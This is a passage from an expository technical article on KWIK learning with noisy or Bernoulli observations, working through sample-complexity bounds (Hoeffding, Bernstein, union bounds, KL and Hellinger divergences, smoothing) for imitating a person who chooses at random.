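# KWIK learning of probabilities and noisy outputs, and its use in imitating people who choose at random

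## Learning with the option to say "I don't know" when answers are random

KWIK learning, short for "knows what it knows", is a framework in computational learning theory, which studies how much data an algorithm needs to learn reliably. A KWIK learner receives questions one at a time. It must answer each one accurately or reply "I don't know", written ⊥, which it may do only a limited number of times. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced the framework and listed problems that algorithms can solve within it.

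In the simplest of these problems, the learner sees the right answer each time it replies ⊥, but in others it never sees the right answer. For example, it may have to state the probability that a coin lands heads when it sees only heads or tails. Software that imitates a person faces the same difficulty if the person sometimes acts differently in the same situation, because it has to estimate how likely each choice is from the individual choices it sees.

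### The protocol

The learner and its environment (whatever supplies the questions) both know a hypothesis class H, which is the set of functions from inputs to outputs that the learner considers possible. They also both know two numbers, an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. Before the run starts the environment picks a function h\* and keeps it hidden. Each step then goes like this:

1. The environment picks an input x and shows it to the learner.
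2. The learner replies with a prediction ŷ or with ⊥.
3. If the reply was ⊥, the learner sees an observation z, which depends on the target y = h\*(x). If the reply was a prediction, it sees nothing.

Every prediction must lie within ε of the target, and a single larger error makes the run a failure. The number of ⊥ replies in a run must also stay below a limit B(ε, δ), the KWIK bound, which should ideally grow no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that describe H. The learner may break these conditions in at most a fraction δ of runs. Both conditions are needed because a learner could meet the first by always replying ⊥ and the second by always guessing.

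The accuracy condition assumes that the problem is realizable, meaning that h\* is in H. Balsubramani (2015) points out in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* that the condition makes no sense otherwise. Li and colleagues, however, require the limit on ⊥ to hold even when h\* is outside H, so a learner with the wrong hypothesis class still stops answering ⊥, and its predictions then have no accuracy guarantee.

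The protocol does not require inputs to come from a fixed distribution. The environment may be adaptive, choosing each input in response to what the learner has done so far, whereas an oblivious environment fixes the whole sequence in advance. The environment can also hold back a difficult input for a million steps, so a learner cannot stop asking merely because it has done well recently.

This strictness comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-MAX*, gave an algorithm in which the agent initially assumes that every action in every state earns the maximal reward, and corrects that assumption with experience. As Li and colleagues describe it, R-MAX estimates the probability of each next state after each action, and separates the estimates that are already accurate ("known") from those that need more experience ("unknown").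 The agent seeks out the unknown ones. Li and colleagues proposed KWIK to describe the property of the estimator that makes this work. Since the agent's behaviour determines which states it visits next, the inputs depend on the learner in complicated ways, and a guarantee that held only for independent draws would be of little use. The agent also sees only which state came next, never its probability, so random observations were part of the problem from the start.

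### When the learner sees the right answer

Suppose first that observations have no noise, so z = y. If there are finitely many inputs, the learner can memorize the answers. It replies ⊥ the first time an input appears, records the answer in a table, and repeats that answer whenever the input returns. The learner replies ⊥ at most once per input, so the KWIK bound is the number of inputs.

If H is finite, the learner can enumerate instead. It keeps a list of all hypotheses that agree with everything seen so far. If every hypothesis on the list predicts the same answer for a new input, the learner gives that answer, which must be right because h\* is still on the list. If they disagree, it replies ⊥, sees the answer, and crosses off every hypothesis that predicted something else. Each ⊥ removes at least one hypothesis but never h\*, so the learner can reply ⊥ at most |H| − 1 times.

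Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with the example of a bar. Its n patrons include one instigator and one peacemaker, and a fight breaks out whenever the instigator is there without the peacemaker. The learner sees which patrons are present each night and must predict whether there will be a fight. With ten patrons there are 1,024 possible groups to memorize, but only 90 ways to assign the two roles, so enumeration replies ⊥ at most 89 times.

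Forbidding mistakes can force a learner to abstain far more often, though. Balsubramani gives the case of a function that is positive on exactly one of 2ⁿ inputs. A learner that may err can say "negative" every time and will be wrong once. A KWIK learner cannot risk that error, so in the worst case it has to see 2ⁿ − 1 examples before it is sure. Balsubramani also reports a bound for a modified form of enumeration: with 10,000 hypotheses, the learner abstains at most 200 times if one mistake is allowed, compared with 9,999 times if none is.

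Recent work on abstention often makes a trade of this kind. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) studies a stream of random inputs into which an adversary inserts its own. Every mistake counts against the learner, but abstentions count only on the genuine inputs. When the adversary fixes its inputs in advance, the learner can keep both counts to the order of √(dT) over T rounds, where d measures the richness of the hypothesis class. The paper also treats the reverse of KWIK's feedback rule, so that the learner sees the label only if it makes a prediction, whereas a KWIK learner gets data only by answering ⊥. The labels in the paper are noise-free, so seeing an input's label once is still enough to learn the correct answer for that input.

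### When the learner sees only evidence of it

Li and colleagues allow for two kinds of random observation. In the Bernoulli case, the target y is a probability, and the learner sees 1 with probability y and 0 otherwise. With additive noise, the learner sees y + η, where η is a random error that averages zero. For example, a road that takes 3 minutes on average might take 3.4 minutes today and 2.7 tomorrow. In both cases, accuracy is measured against y rather than the observation. A learner that predicts 0.7 for a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads is exactly right, however the next toss lands.

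Li and colleagues remark that the coin problem would be trivial, with a KWIK bound of 1, if the learner could observe the probability itself. Both noise-free algorithms fail when the learner sees tosses instead. With the 0.7 coin, for example, memorization stores either 1 or 0 after one toss, so the learner's next answer is off by 0.3 or 0.7. Both errors exceed an ε of 0.1, so the run fails.

Enumeration can eliminate the true hypothesis when outcomes are random. Say H contains two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads with probability 0.5 and that it does so with probability 0.9, and the first toss comes up heads. If the learner records heads as 1 and treats that as the right answer, it eliminates both hypotheses, including the true one, because neither predicted exactly 1. The toss should eliminate neither. Heads is 1.8 times as likely under the 0.9 hypothesis, so the learner has some evidence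 for 0.9, which later tails could reverse. A single outcome can only rule out a hypothesis that gave it probability zero. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) makes this point about learners that copy a person who acts at random, where the randomness makes "single-elimination-style learning" impossible.

So the learner has to reply ⊥ to the same question repeatedly and pool the outputs it observes. The number of repetitions depends on ε and δ, so the bound on ⊥ replies depends on the sample size needed as well as the number of distinct things to learn. In 2008, Li and colleagues found no general way to convert any noise-free KWIK algorithm into one that handles noise, and they listed this as an open problem.

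### Not knowing the odds, and knowing that they are even

When answers are random, a learner can be uncertain for two reasons. It may be unsure of a coin's next toss because it doesn't know the coin's bias, or because the toss is random even when the bias is known. The machine-learning literature calls the first epistemic uncertainty and the second aleatoric uncertainty. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives the example of someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and is far surer of its bias than someone who has tossed it a handful of times, although each further toss is as random as ever.

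In KWIK, a learner should answer ⊥ only when it does not know the target, which here is a probability. A learner that knows a coin is fair should therefore answer 0.5, even though it cannot predict the next toss. If it answered ⊥ whenever the outcome was unpredictable, it would do so every time it was asked about the coin, and no finite KWIK bound on the number of ⊥ answers could hold.

The opposite error is to answer 0.5 before the first toss because there is no reason to favour either side. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, that answer is off by 0.4. An answer of 0.5 can thus be based on thorough knowledge of the coin or on none, and the probability alone does not show which. A separate "I don't know" reply removes the ambiguity. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) make a similar separation in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* by scoring ignorance and randomness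 separately. As the tosses of a fair coin accumulate, the score for ignorance falls to zero and the score for randomness rises to its maximum.

More data does not always reduce a learner's ignorance, however. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a problem with two inputs and a hidden bit. Labels at the first input are fair coin flips unrelated to the bit, and the label at the second is the bit itself. A learner trained only on the first input learns nothing about the bit, no matter how much data it collects, although a single observation at the second would reveal it. The KWIK protocol avoids this problem because whenever the learner outputs ⊥, it receives an observation at that same input.

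That helps less when observations are noisy. If an input never recurs, the learner gets only one draw there, which gives little information about the probability. It then needs some structure in H that makes draws at other inputs evidence about this one. A class of arbitrary, unrelated probabilities over infinitely many inputs has no such structure, so the learner would have to keep replying ⊥ forever.

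### A person who goes left 70% of the time

A stochastic demonstrator is a person or policy whose action in a given situation comes from a probability distribution. An imitator acts in the demonstrator's place and tries to act with the same probabilities. When it does not know them, it can query the demonstrator, which means letting the demonstrator choose and learning from the choice. In KWIK terms, the situation is the input, the action probabilities are the target, one actual choice is the observation, and the query is ⊥. A query takes the demonstrator's time but does not distort behaviour, since the demonstrator's own choice has the right distribution.

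*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. The mentor's policy assigns one action to each input, so a single query reveals everything the mentor would ever do at that input. A query to a stochastic mentor would reveal only one draw from the mentor's distribution over actions.

Consider a person who reaches the same fork every day and goes left 70% of the time and right 30%, with no pattern that anyone could exploit. One way to grade an imitator is by agreement: how often does its choice coincide with the person's, if both choose independently? Another is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Dhanakshirur and Tewari (2026), in *Combinatorial Characterizations of the Learnability of Conditional Distributions*,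 write it as half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|

An imitator that always goes left agrees with the person 70% of the time. Its distance from the person is ½(|0.7 − 1| + |0.3 − 0|) = 0.3. An imitator that goes left with probability 0.7 agrees only when both go left or both go right, which happens 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, but its distance is zero.

| Imitator's rule | Agreement with the person | Total variation distance |
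| --- | --- | --- |
| Always left | 70% | 0.3 |
| Left with probability 0.7 | 58% | 0 |
| Left with probability 0.5 | 50% | 0.2 |

Even the imitator that flips a fair coin is closer to the person in distribution than the one that always goes left, although it agrees with the person least often of the three. In general, an imitator that goes left with probability q agrees with the person a fraction 0.3 + 0.4q of the time. This is highest at q = 1, so training an imitator to maximize agreement pushes it towards always going left. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) replaces the count of disagreements with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes an imitator more the less probability it gave to the action the expert took. The paper shows that minimizing this loss estimates the distribution of the expert's behaviour even when the expert is random, provided the expert's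 policy is in the learner's policy class.

The two grades also require different amounts of knowledge. To maximize agreement at the fork, the imitator only has to learn that left is more likely, so an estimate of 0.55 works as well as 0.7. Dhanakshirur and Tewari trace this separation between learning a decision rule and learning the underlying probabilities to 1994 work by Kearns and Schapire.

People do behave this way in experiments. *Explaining Human Choices with Simple Vector Representations* (DiBerardino and Anderson, 2025) describes a 2009 study by Koehler and James in which participants earned 50 cents each time they correctly guessed the colour of a marble from an urn that they knew held 30 green and 10 red. Always guessing green would have won 75% of the time, but most participants guessed each colour about as often as it occurred, which wins about 62.5% of the time. In the paper's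 own hide-and-seek experiments, a mixture of this matching habit and the habit of always taking the most likely option fitted seekers' choices well. By the paper's formula, someone who mixes the two habits equally and is looking for an opponent who hides in one room 70% of the time and another 30% will choose the more likely room 85% of the time. An imitator of that person has to learn the 85%, which can't be worked out from the opponent's 70% alone because it also depends on how the person mixes the two habits.

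Whether an imitator's errors in the distribution matter depends on what the choices are for. Cohen and colleagues give an example where they do. Each night, an employee of a travel agency decides what sort of restaurant to recommend to a client, including whether it should have a Michelin star and whether it should serve unfamiliar local dishes. Clients want variety, which the employee provides by intuition, without being able to write down the probabilities. A client quits once the recommendations so far are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of probabilities as under the right one. Suppose a client wants local specialties two nights in three, and an imitator, having noticed that "yes" is the more likely answer, recommends them every night. Each recommendation is 1.5 times as likely under "always" as under "two nights in three". After twelve nights the ratio is 1.5¹², or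 about 130, so the client quits by then.

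## How many samples fix a coin's bias or a distribution over actions

To go left as often as a person does, an imitator must estimate one probability from a record of the person's lefts and rights. This is the same problem as learning a coin's bias, for which Li and colleagues give a simple KWIK learner. The learner replies ⊥ the first T times, seeing one toss each time, and from then on answers p̂, the fraction of those tosses that came up heads. T must be large enough that p̂ is within ε of the true probability p in all but a fraction δ of runs.

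### The coin learner's bound

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of samples needed to estimate a coin's bias or a distribution over actions. It limits how far the average of independent bounded quantities is likely to differ from its expected value.

1. Let S be the number of heads minus its expected value, Tp. The estimate is too high by ε or more when S ≥ Tε, which for any s > 0 is the same as e^(sS) ≥ e^(sTε). A non-negative quantity with mean m reaches the level c with probability at most m/c (Markov's inequality), so the chance of this is at most e^(−sTε) times the mean of e^(sS).
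2. The tosses are independent, so the mean of e^(sS) is a product of T factors, one for each toss. Hoeffding proved that each factor is at most e^(s²/8) when the quantity lies between 0 and 1.
3. The chance is therefore at most exp(Ts²/8 − sTε). This is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2Tε²).
4. The same argument covers estimates that are too low, so the total chance of an error of ε or more is at most 2exp(−2Tε²).

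Setting that expression equal to δ and solving for T gives the KWIK bound:

T = (1/(2ε²)) ln(2/δ)

| Accuracy ε | Failure probability δ | Tosses needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 185 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 1,060 |
| 0.05 | 0.000001 | 2,902 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 26,492 |

The sample count rises much faster with accuracy than with confidence. Cutting the failure probability δ from one in a hundred to one in a million less than triples the count, because the count grows only logarithmically in 1/δ. Making the answer five times as accurate multiplies the count by 25. A person who reaches the fork once a day supplies 1,060 choices in just under three years, but 26,492 would take more than 72 years.

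In general, no algorithm can avoid the 1/ε² factor. If one coin's probability of heads is slightly below 0.5 − ε and another's is slightly above 0.5 + ε, no single estimate is accurate for both, so a learner that meets its guarantee can also tell the coins apart. Over T tosses, the expected numbers of heads differ by about 2εT, while each number has a standard deviation of about √T/2, so the difference becomes clear only when T is on the order of 1/ε². More exactly, the two error probabilities of any rule for telling the coins apart add up to at least ½(1 − 4ε²)^T. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, any learner therefore needs at least 321 tosses.

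The coin learner uses 1,060 samples, so there is some slack. Part of it comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For a fair coin, the normal approximation to the number of heads gives a requirement of about 664. The relative slack shrinks as δ gets smaller, and for very small δ the leading constant of ½ is the best possible.

### Fewer tosses for a person who rarely varies

The two coins in that argument are nearly fair, and nearly fair coins are the hardest to measure. The variance of a single toss is σ² = p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0196 at p = 0.02. Hoeffding's inequality ignores this. Bernstein's inequality takes it into account, and bounds the chance of an error of ε or more by 2exp(−Tε²/(2σ² + 2ε/3)). The count becomes:

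T = ((2σ² + 2ε/3)/ε²) ln(2/δ)

For someone who turns right 2% of the time, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 154 choices, compared with 1,060 from Hoeffding's bound. At ε = 0.01, it gives 2,431 instead of 26,492. As σ² approaches zero, the second term dominates and the number of choices grows in proportion to 1/ε. For a fair coin at ε = 0.05, the formula gives 1,131, slightly more than Hoeffding's 1,060.

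The figure of 154 shows how quickly the estimate settles, but a learner can use it as a stopping point only if it knows the variance in advance. For a coin, knowing the variance is nearly the same as knowing the bias. If p(1 − p) = 0.0196, then p is either 0.02 or 0.98, and the majority of three tosses picks the right one with probability 99.9%. A learner that doesn't know the variance has to find out from the tosses that the person rarely varies, and then stop early.

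### When the learner may stop early

Stopping early carries a risk that a fixed count avoids. When the learner sets T before the first toss, the inequality applies directly, even if an adaptive environment decides when to ask about the coin, because the environment can't influence how the coin lands.

Suppose instead that the learner computes an ordinary 99% confidence interval after every toss, using the variance estimated so far, and commits once the interval extends at most 0.05 on either side of p̂. After one toss the estimated variance is zero, so the interval has no width and the learner commits to 0 or 1. Requiring at least ten tosses only partly helps. A coin with p = 0.1 lands tails ten times in a row 35% of the time, and the learner then commits to 0, which is off by 0.1. The rule therefore fails in at least 35% of runs with this coin, instead of the intended 1%.

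A 99% interval has a 1% chance of missing the true bias at any one time chosen in advance, but this learner checks its interval after every toss, which raises the total chance of a miss above 1%. If the tosses went on forever, the interval would certainly miss at some point. In KWIK the mistake is also permanent, because a learner that has committed sees no more tosses.

The remedy is an interval that is valid at every toss simultaneously. One way to get it is to spread the failure probability over the tosses, allowing δ/(t(t + 1)) at toss t, which adds up to δ over an endless run. With Hoeffding's inequality, the learner would then need 4,417 tosses to reach ε = 0.05 at δ = 0.01, about four times the fixed count. The extra tosses would bring no benefit, because the width of a Hoeffding interval depends only on t and the learner could have worked out the stopping time beforehand. Continuous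 checking helps only with intervals that narrow when the data show little variation.

A compromise that needs fewer tosses is to plan a small number of looks at the data. Suppose the learner looks after 200 tosses and, if the result isn't clear enough, continues to a fixed final count, with half of δ reserved for each look. At the first look it uses an exact binomial interval that allows a 0.25% chance of error in each direction. Four heads would be enough for it to answer 0.02, because a coin with p = 0.07 or more gives four heads or fewer at most 0.14% of the time. Five heads would also be enough, but six would not. Hoeffding's bound with δ = 0.005 gives a final count of 1,199 tosses.

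A coin with p = 0.02 passes the first look in nearly four out of five runs, so the learner uses about 413 tosses on average. A fair coin needs 139 more tosses than under the plain rule. Because the KWIK bound is a worst case, it rises from 1,060 to 1,199, even though a demonstrator whose actions rarely vary has to answer far fewer queries.

### Many situations, each with its own odds

A person may act with different probabilities in different situations. If the situations are unrelated, the learner can run a separate coin learner for each. This is an instance of the input-partition rule, which applies when the inputs fall into k groups and a KWIK learner exists for each group. The combined learner passes each input to its group's learner, and its bound is the sum of the separate bounds.

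A run fails if any answer is inaccurate, so each learner needs a lower failure probability than the run as a whole. If 100 situations each fail independently 1% of the time, at least one fails in 63% of runs. With k learners, giving each a failure probability of δ/k instead of δ keeps the total at most δ, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. This is the union bound, and it doesn't require independence.

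For 100 unrelated situations at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, each learner is allowed a failure probability of 0.0001 and needs 1,981 tosses instead of 1,060, for a total of 198,100. Most of that total comes from having 100 situations to learn separately, since the stricter confidence requirement less than doubles it. The total is a worst case because the imitator makes no queries about situations that never arise. If a situation arises only 50 times, the imitator makes 50 queries and never gives an answer of its own. When situations resemble one another, a model that shares data between them, such as a linear one, can need far fewer samples.

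### More than two actions

Most choices have more than two options, so the target is usually a distribution over n actions. Learning one from samples is often called dice learning, after a die whose faces have unknown probabilities. Total variation distance is again the natural measure of accuracy, because it limits the error in the probability of every event, such as "the person takes one of the three riskiest actions". *How Does Independence Help Generalization?* (2022) gives another reason to use it, which is that it limits the error in the average of every function with values between 0 and 1. If each action has a loss in that range, an imitator whose action distribution is within ε of the person's has an expected loss within ε of the person's.

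The obvious method is to treat each action as a coin (the person either took it or didn't) and learn n probabilities separately. This is a case of the output-combination rule, in which k learners each predict one part of an answer and the combined learner returns ⊥ whenever any of them does. If accuracy ε′ on every part guarantees accuracy ε on the whole, for some ε′ smaller than ε, then the total bound is the sum of the parts' bounds at accuracy ε′ and failure probability δ/k. The sum suffices because each ⊥ from the combined learner trains at least one part that returned ⊥.

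For dice, total variation is half the sum of n errors, so each probability has to be accurate to 2ε/n. Putting that into the coin bound, with δ/n for the failure probability, gives:

T = (n²/(8ε²)) ln(2n/δ)

The learner can skip the general rule's extra factor of n because each observed action counts as one toss of all n coins. The n² factor remains, but it is larger than necessary because it allows for all n estimates being off by the maximum amount at once. Errors in different actions are mostly unrelated, and each tends to be small when the action is rare.

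A better derivation uses the definition of total variation as the largest error over events. An event is a set of actions, and n actions form 2ⁿ sets. For each set, whether the person's choice falls in it is a coin toss, so by Hoeffding's inequality the sample overestimates its probability by ε or more with a chance of at most exp(−2Tε²). Overestimates are all that matter here, because underestimating a set means overestimating its complement by the same amount. The union bound over all sets then gives 2ⁿ exp(−2Tε²) as the chance that any of them is wrong, and setting this equal to δ gives:

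T = (n ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2ε²)

The number of samples needed depends on the logarithm of the number of events, which is exponential in n, so it grows only in proportion to n. *The Optimal Approximation Factor in Density Estimation* (2019) relies on the same fact when it treats a sample of order n/ε² as enough to estimate the probability of every event. The table compares the two methods for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01.

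| Actions | Each probability separately | All events together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1,199 | 1,199 |
| 10 | 38,005 | 2,308 |
| 100 | 4,951,744 | 14,784 |

With two actions, the count is slightly above the coin learner's 1,060 because the 2ⁿ sets include the empty set and the set of all actions, whose estimated probabilities can't be wrong. Without them, two sets remain and the formula gives exactly the coin bound. For 100 unrelated situations with ten actions each, the input-partition rule raises the count from 2,308 to 3,229 per situation, or 322,900 in total.

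A smaller sample count for dice learning, (n/(8ε²)) ln(2n/δ), also appears in the KWIK literature. It is the count for separate estimates with n in place of n², and it seems to be too small. For a fair coin, with n = 2 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives T ≈ 1.5/ε², which puts an error of ε at 2.45 standard deviations. For small ε the normal approximation is good, and it gives a failure probability of about 1.4% instead of the intended 1%. The gap widens as δ shrinks. At δ = 0.000001 the estimate for the fair coin fails about once in 10,000 runs, nearly a hundred times too often. The formula scales reasonably with n and ε, so it is adequate for order-of-magnitude claims, but an imitator that used it as a stopping rule would stop sampling too soon.

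The constant can also be validly improved when there are many actions. *Pure Exploration Bandit Problem with General Reward Functions Depending on Full Distributions*, a 2021 paper on choosing among random rewards, bounds the error after T samples by √(n/(4T)) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2T)). The first term bounds the average total variation distance. The second allows for unlucky samples, and it has the same form as the error for a coin because changing one of the T observations moves the distance by at most 1/T. For ten actions this bound requires 3,841 samples, which is more than the union over events requires. For 1,000 actions it requires about 120,100, compared with 139,600 for the union.

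Neither method changes the order of growth, (n + ln(1/δ))/ε², and no method can reduce it. To see why, suppose the actions come in n/2 pairs, and in each pair one action is slightly more likely than the other. A learner that is close in total variation must identify the likelier action in most pairs. Each pair receives only about 2T/n of the T observations and needs on the order of 1/ε², just as a single coin does, so T must be at least on the order of n/ε². *A short note on learning discrete distributions* (Canonne, 2020) collects simple proofs of these sample counts, which had circulated among specialists as folklore.

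Structure among the actions can affect the number of samples more than any of these constants. Suppose that each action consists of 20 independent yes-or-no features, like the Michelin star and the local dishes in the travel agency example. Learning the choice as one die with 2²⁰ faces takes about 145 million samples at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. Learning each feature separately and applying the output-combination rule takes about 664,000, because the total error is at most the sum of the errors in the independent features, so learning each feature to within ε/20 is enough. If the features are correlated, the imitator can get each one right and still get the combinations badly wrong.

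### Actions that never appear in the sample

An estimate can be close to the true distribution in total variation distance and still miss a rare action. Suppose the person at the fork goes left 70% of the time, goes right 29.9% and turns back 0.1%. For three actions at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the dice learner needs 1,337 samples. There is a 26% chance that none of them shows the person turning back. The learner then gives turning back probability zero but still meets its guarantee, because the omission contributes only 0.001 to the distance, well below the 0.05 allowed.

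Two other measures treat the omission more severely. With p for the person's distribution and q for the imitator's, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence, also called relative entropy) and the squared Hellinger distance are:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y))

H²(p, q) = Σ (√p(y) − √q(y))²

Some authors put a factor of ½ in front of the second sum. Without it, the three measures satisfy TV² ≤ H² ≤ KL. *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (van der Hoeven, Olkhovskaia and van Erven, 2025) uses this inequality to convert lower bounds on one measure into lower bounds on another. A small KL divergence therefore guarantees a small total variation distance, but the converse fails. If q(y) is zero for an action that the person takes, even rarely, the KL divergence is infinite.

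A common fix, which goes back to Laplace, is to count every action once more than it occurred. This add-one smoothing gives an action seen N times out of T the probability (N + 1)/(T + n), where n is the number of possible actions. If the 1,337 choices were 936 lefts and 401 rights, turning back, the third possible action, gets a probability of 1/1,340 instead of zero.

| Imitator's distribution | Total variation | Hellinger distance H | KL(p‖q) | KL(q‖p) |
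| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain frequencies | 0.001 | 0.032 | infinite | 0.001 |
| Add-one smoothing | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.00004 | 0.00004 |

Total variation can't tell the two apart, but the Hellinger distance can, and it stays finite. *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022) uses the fact that distinguishing two distributions takes on the order of 1/H² samples, where H is the Hellinger distance between them. For the plain frequencies that is about 1,000 samples, which makes sense because the person turns back about once in 1,000 choices, and seeing it once is enough to distinguish the distributions. The earlier lower bound of 321 tosses for a coin also depends on this distance, because H² is about 4ε² for coins with probabilities 0.5 − ε and 0.5 + ε.

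Hellinger distance also suits actions with many independent features, because the squared distance of the whole is at most the sum of the squared distances of its parts. With twenty features, a squared error of ε²/20 on each is therefore enough, whereas the output-combination rule required an error of ε/20, whose square is ε²/400. The number of samples then grows roughly in proportion to the number of features instead of its square. *Statistical Guarantees for Probabilistic Circuit Parameter Learning* (2026), which studies models built up from simple distributions, works mainly with squared Hellinger distance partly for this reason, and also states its sample counts in total variation and reverse KL divergence.

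Reverse KL divergence is KL(q‖p), with the two distributions exchanged. The order matters for an imitator because KL(p‖q) is infinite when the imitator rules out something the person does, while KL(q‖p) is infinite when the imitator does something the person never does. Smoothing prevents the first problem but can cause the second. If the person would never turn back, the plain frequencies correctly give turning back a probability of zero, while the smoothed imitator turns back once in 1,340 choices.

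The travel agency's client measures the reverse divergence, KL(q‖p), because the client quits based on a likelihood ratio whose logarithm grows by that amount each night on average. For the imitator that always recommends local dishes, KL(q‖p) is ln 1.5, or about 0.405. The client would quit at once after a recommendation to which the right distribution gives probability zero.

Plain frequencies do well by this standard, because an action the person never takes can't appear in the sample. Mourtada (2025), in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy*, reports a bound due to Agrawal: with probability at least 1 − δ, the reverse divergence of the plain frequencies is below 6(n + ln(1/δ))/T, whatever the true distribution. So an imitator that only has to act can do without smoothing. One that also has to judge how probable the person's next choice is, for instance to compare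 two explanations of their behaviour, has to avoid giving zero probability to actions that are merely missing from the sample. Mourtada gives forecasting and language modelling as examples, since a language model has to allow for sentences that were not in its training data.

### The price of high confidence in KL divergence

For add-one smoothing, the expected value of KL(p‖q) is at most n/T. But KWIK requires a guarantee that holds in all but a fraction δ of runs, and a bound on the expected value gives only a weak guarantee of this kind. With three actions and 1,337 samples, the expected divergence is at most 0.0022, from which Markov's inequality guarantees only that the divergence is at most 0.22 in at least 99% of runs.

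Closing that gap has taken surprisingly long for such a basic problem. Canonne, Sun and Suresh (2023), in *Concentration Bounds for Discrete Distribution Estimation in KL Divergence*, proved that the divergence of the add-one estimate is, up to a constant factor, at most (n + √n ln^(5/2)(1/δ))/T. Squared total variation and squared Hellinger distance both achieve (n + ln(1/δ))/T, and it was natural to expect the same for KL divergence. In 2025 Mourtada and van der Hoeven and colleagues, working independently, showed that this is impossible. The best rate that any estimator can guarantee is of the order of:

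(n + ln(n) ln(1/δ))/T

The additional ln(n) comes from actions just rare enough to be missing from the samples, as a rough calculation shows. An action with probability ln(1/δ)/T is missing from T samples with a chance of about δ, so a guarantee at level δ has to cover that case. If the learner adds γ imaginary observations to every action, the missing action has an estimated probability of about γ/T and contributes roughly (ln(1/δ)/T) × ln(ln(1/δ)/γ) to the divergence. A larger γ reduces this contribution. But if most of the n actions never occur, the imaginary observations take probability away from the ones that do, which adds about nγ/T to the divergence. Choosing γ = ln(1/δ)/n balances the two contributions and leaves ln(n) ln(1/δ)/T.

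Mourtada proved that a rule of this form is optimal up to constants. The rule adds either one imaginary observation or ln(1/δ)/n of them, whichever is larger, to each of the n actions. With three actions, it adds 1.5 per action at δ = 0.01 and 4.6 at δ = 0.000001. Add-one smoothing, which doesn't depend on δ, has a term ln(1/δ) ln ln(1/δ) in its error bound where the optimal rule has ln(n) ln(1/δ). This is worse when the required confidence is very high compared with the number of actions.

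The more certain we want to be that an imitator's KL divergence is small, the more often it will do things it has never seen the person do. After 1,337 observations of the fork, the setting for δ = 0.000001 would make it turn back about once in 290 choices if it acted on its estimates, compared with once in 1,340 under add-one smoothing. A sensible design might keep two distributions, a smoothed one for weighing evidence and an unsmoothed one for acting.

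Stricter error measures call for adding more imaginary observations. *Estimation of discrete distributions with high probability under χ²-divergence* (2025) studies a divergence that squares each error and divides it by the estimated probability, which penalizes underestimating a rare action even more heavily. Its estimator adds ln(1/δ)/√n imaginary observations per action once δ is below e^(−√n). With n = 3 actions and δ = 0.01, it adds 2.7 per action, compared with 1.5 for KL divergence.

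Van der Hoeven and colleagues show that plain frequencies avoid this difficulty and achieve the ideal rate in KL divergence if every action has a probability of at least 32 ln(n/δ)/T. The constant makes this condition demanding. With three actions, δ = 0.01 and 1,337 samples, every action would need a probability of about 14%. The learner also cannot verify the condition from the sample, because an action too rare to satisfy it may not appear there.

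### When there are too many actions to count

All of these bounds grow with n, which makes them useless when an action is something like a written reply. Ten words from a vocabulary of 1,000 make 10³⁰ possible replies, so collecting n/ε² samples is impractical. But most of these replies are nonsense that no person would write, and some estimators can exploit this without knowing in advance which replies are plausible.

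*Uniform Discrete Diffusion Models are Minimax Optimal for Estimating Distributions* (2026) uses imaginary observations to estimate distributions over sequences of symbols. Its estimator chooses the total number of imaginary observations from the data and spreads them evenly over all possible sequences. Add-one smoothing would instead add one for each of the 10³⁰ possible ten-word replies, which would far outweigh any real sample. The estimator's expected KL divergence depends mainly on the effective support size, which is roughly the number of outcomes likely enough to appear in a sample of the given size. It depends on the total number of possible sequences only through the logarithm, which is about 69 for the ten-word replies.

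This helps when the person's replies are concentrated on a modest number of possibilities, but the learner can't be sure of that beforehand. *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (2020) points out that no sample size works for every distribution when there are infinitely many possible actions. No KWIK bound therefore exists without further assumptions. The paper looks for error bounds that the learner can compute from the sample. If such a bound were valid every time the imitator checked it, the imitator could keep querying until the bound fell below ε. Its answers would be as reliable as those of the dice learner, but the number of queries would depend on how varied the person's actions were, so nobody could state it in advance.

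## Predicting a linear function from noisy observations

An imitator that treats 100 situations as unrelated needs close to 200,000 queries. A linear model can reduce this by sharing data between situations. Each input x is now a list of d numbers (its features), and the target is a weighted sum of them:

y = θ·x = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d

The learner doesn't know the weights θ, but they are the same for every input. An observation at one input therefore helps the learner estimate the weights, and so predict targets at inputs it has never seen.

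### Without noise, d questions are enough

Li and colleagues illustrate the noise-free case with an agent that repeatedly travels from a start to a goal by one of three routes. The agent knows three binary features of every road segment. A segment's cost is the weighted sum of its features, with hidden weights [1, 2, 0]. On its first trip the agent takes the middle route, which has four segments with features [1, 1, 1], costing 3 each, and one with features [1, 0, 0], costing 1. The trip costs 13.

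An ordinary regression might now produce the weights [1, 1, 1], which fit all five costs perfectly. With those weights, the top and bottom routes both appear to cost 14, so the agent would take the middle route forever.

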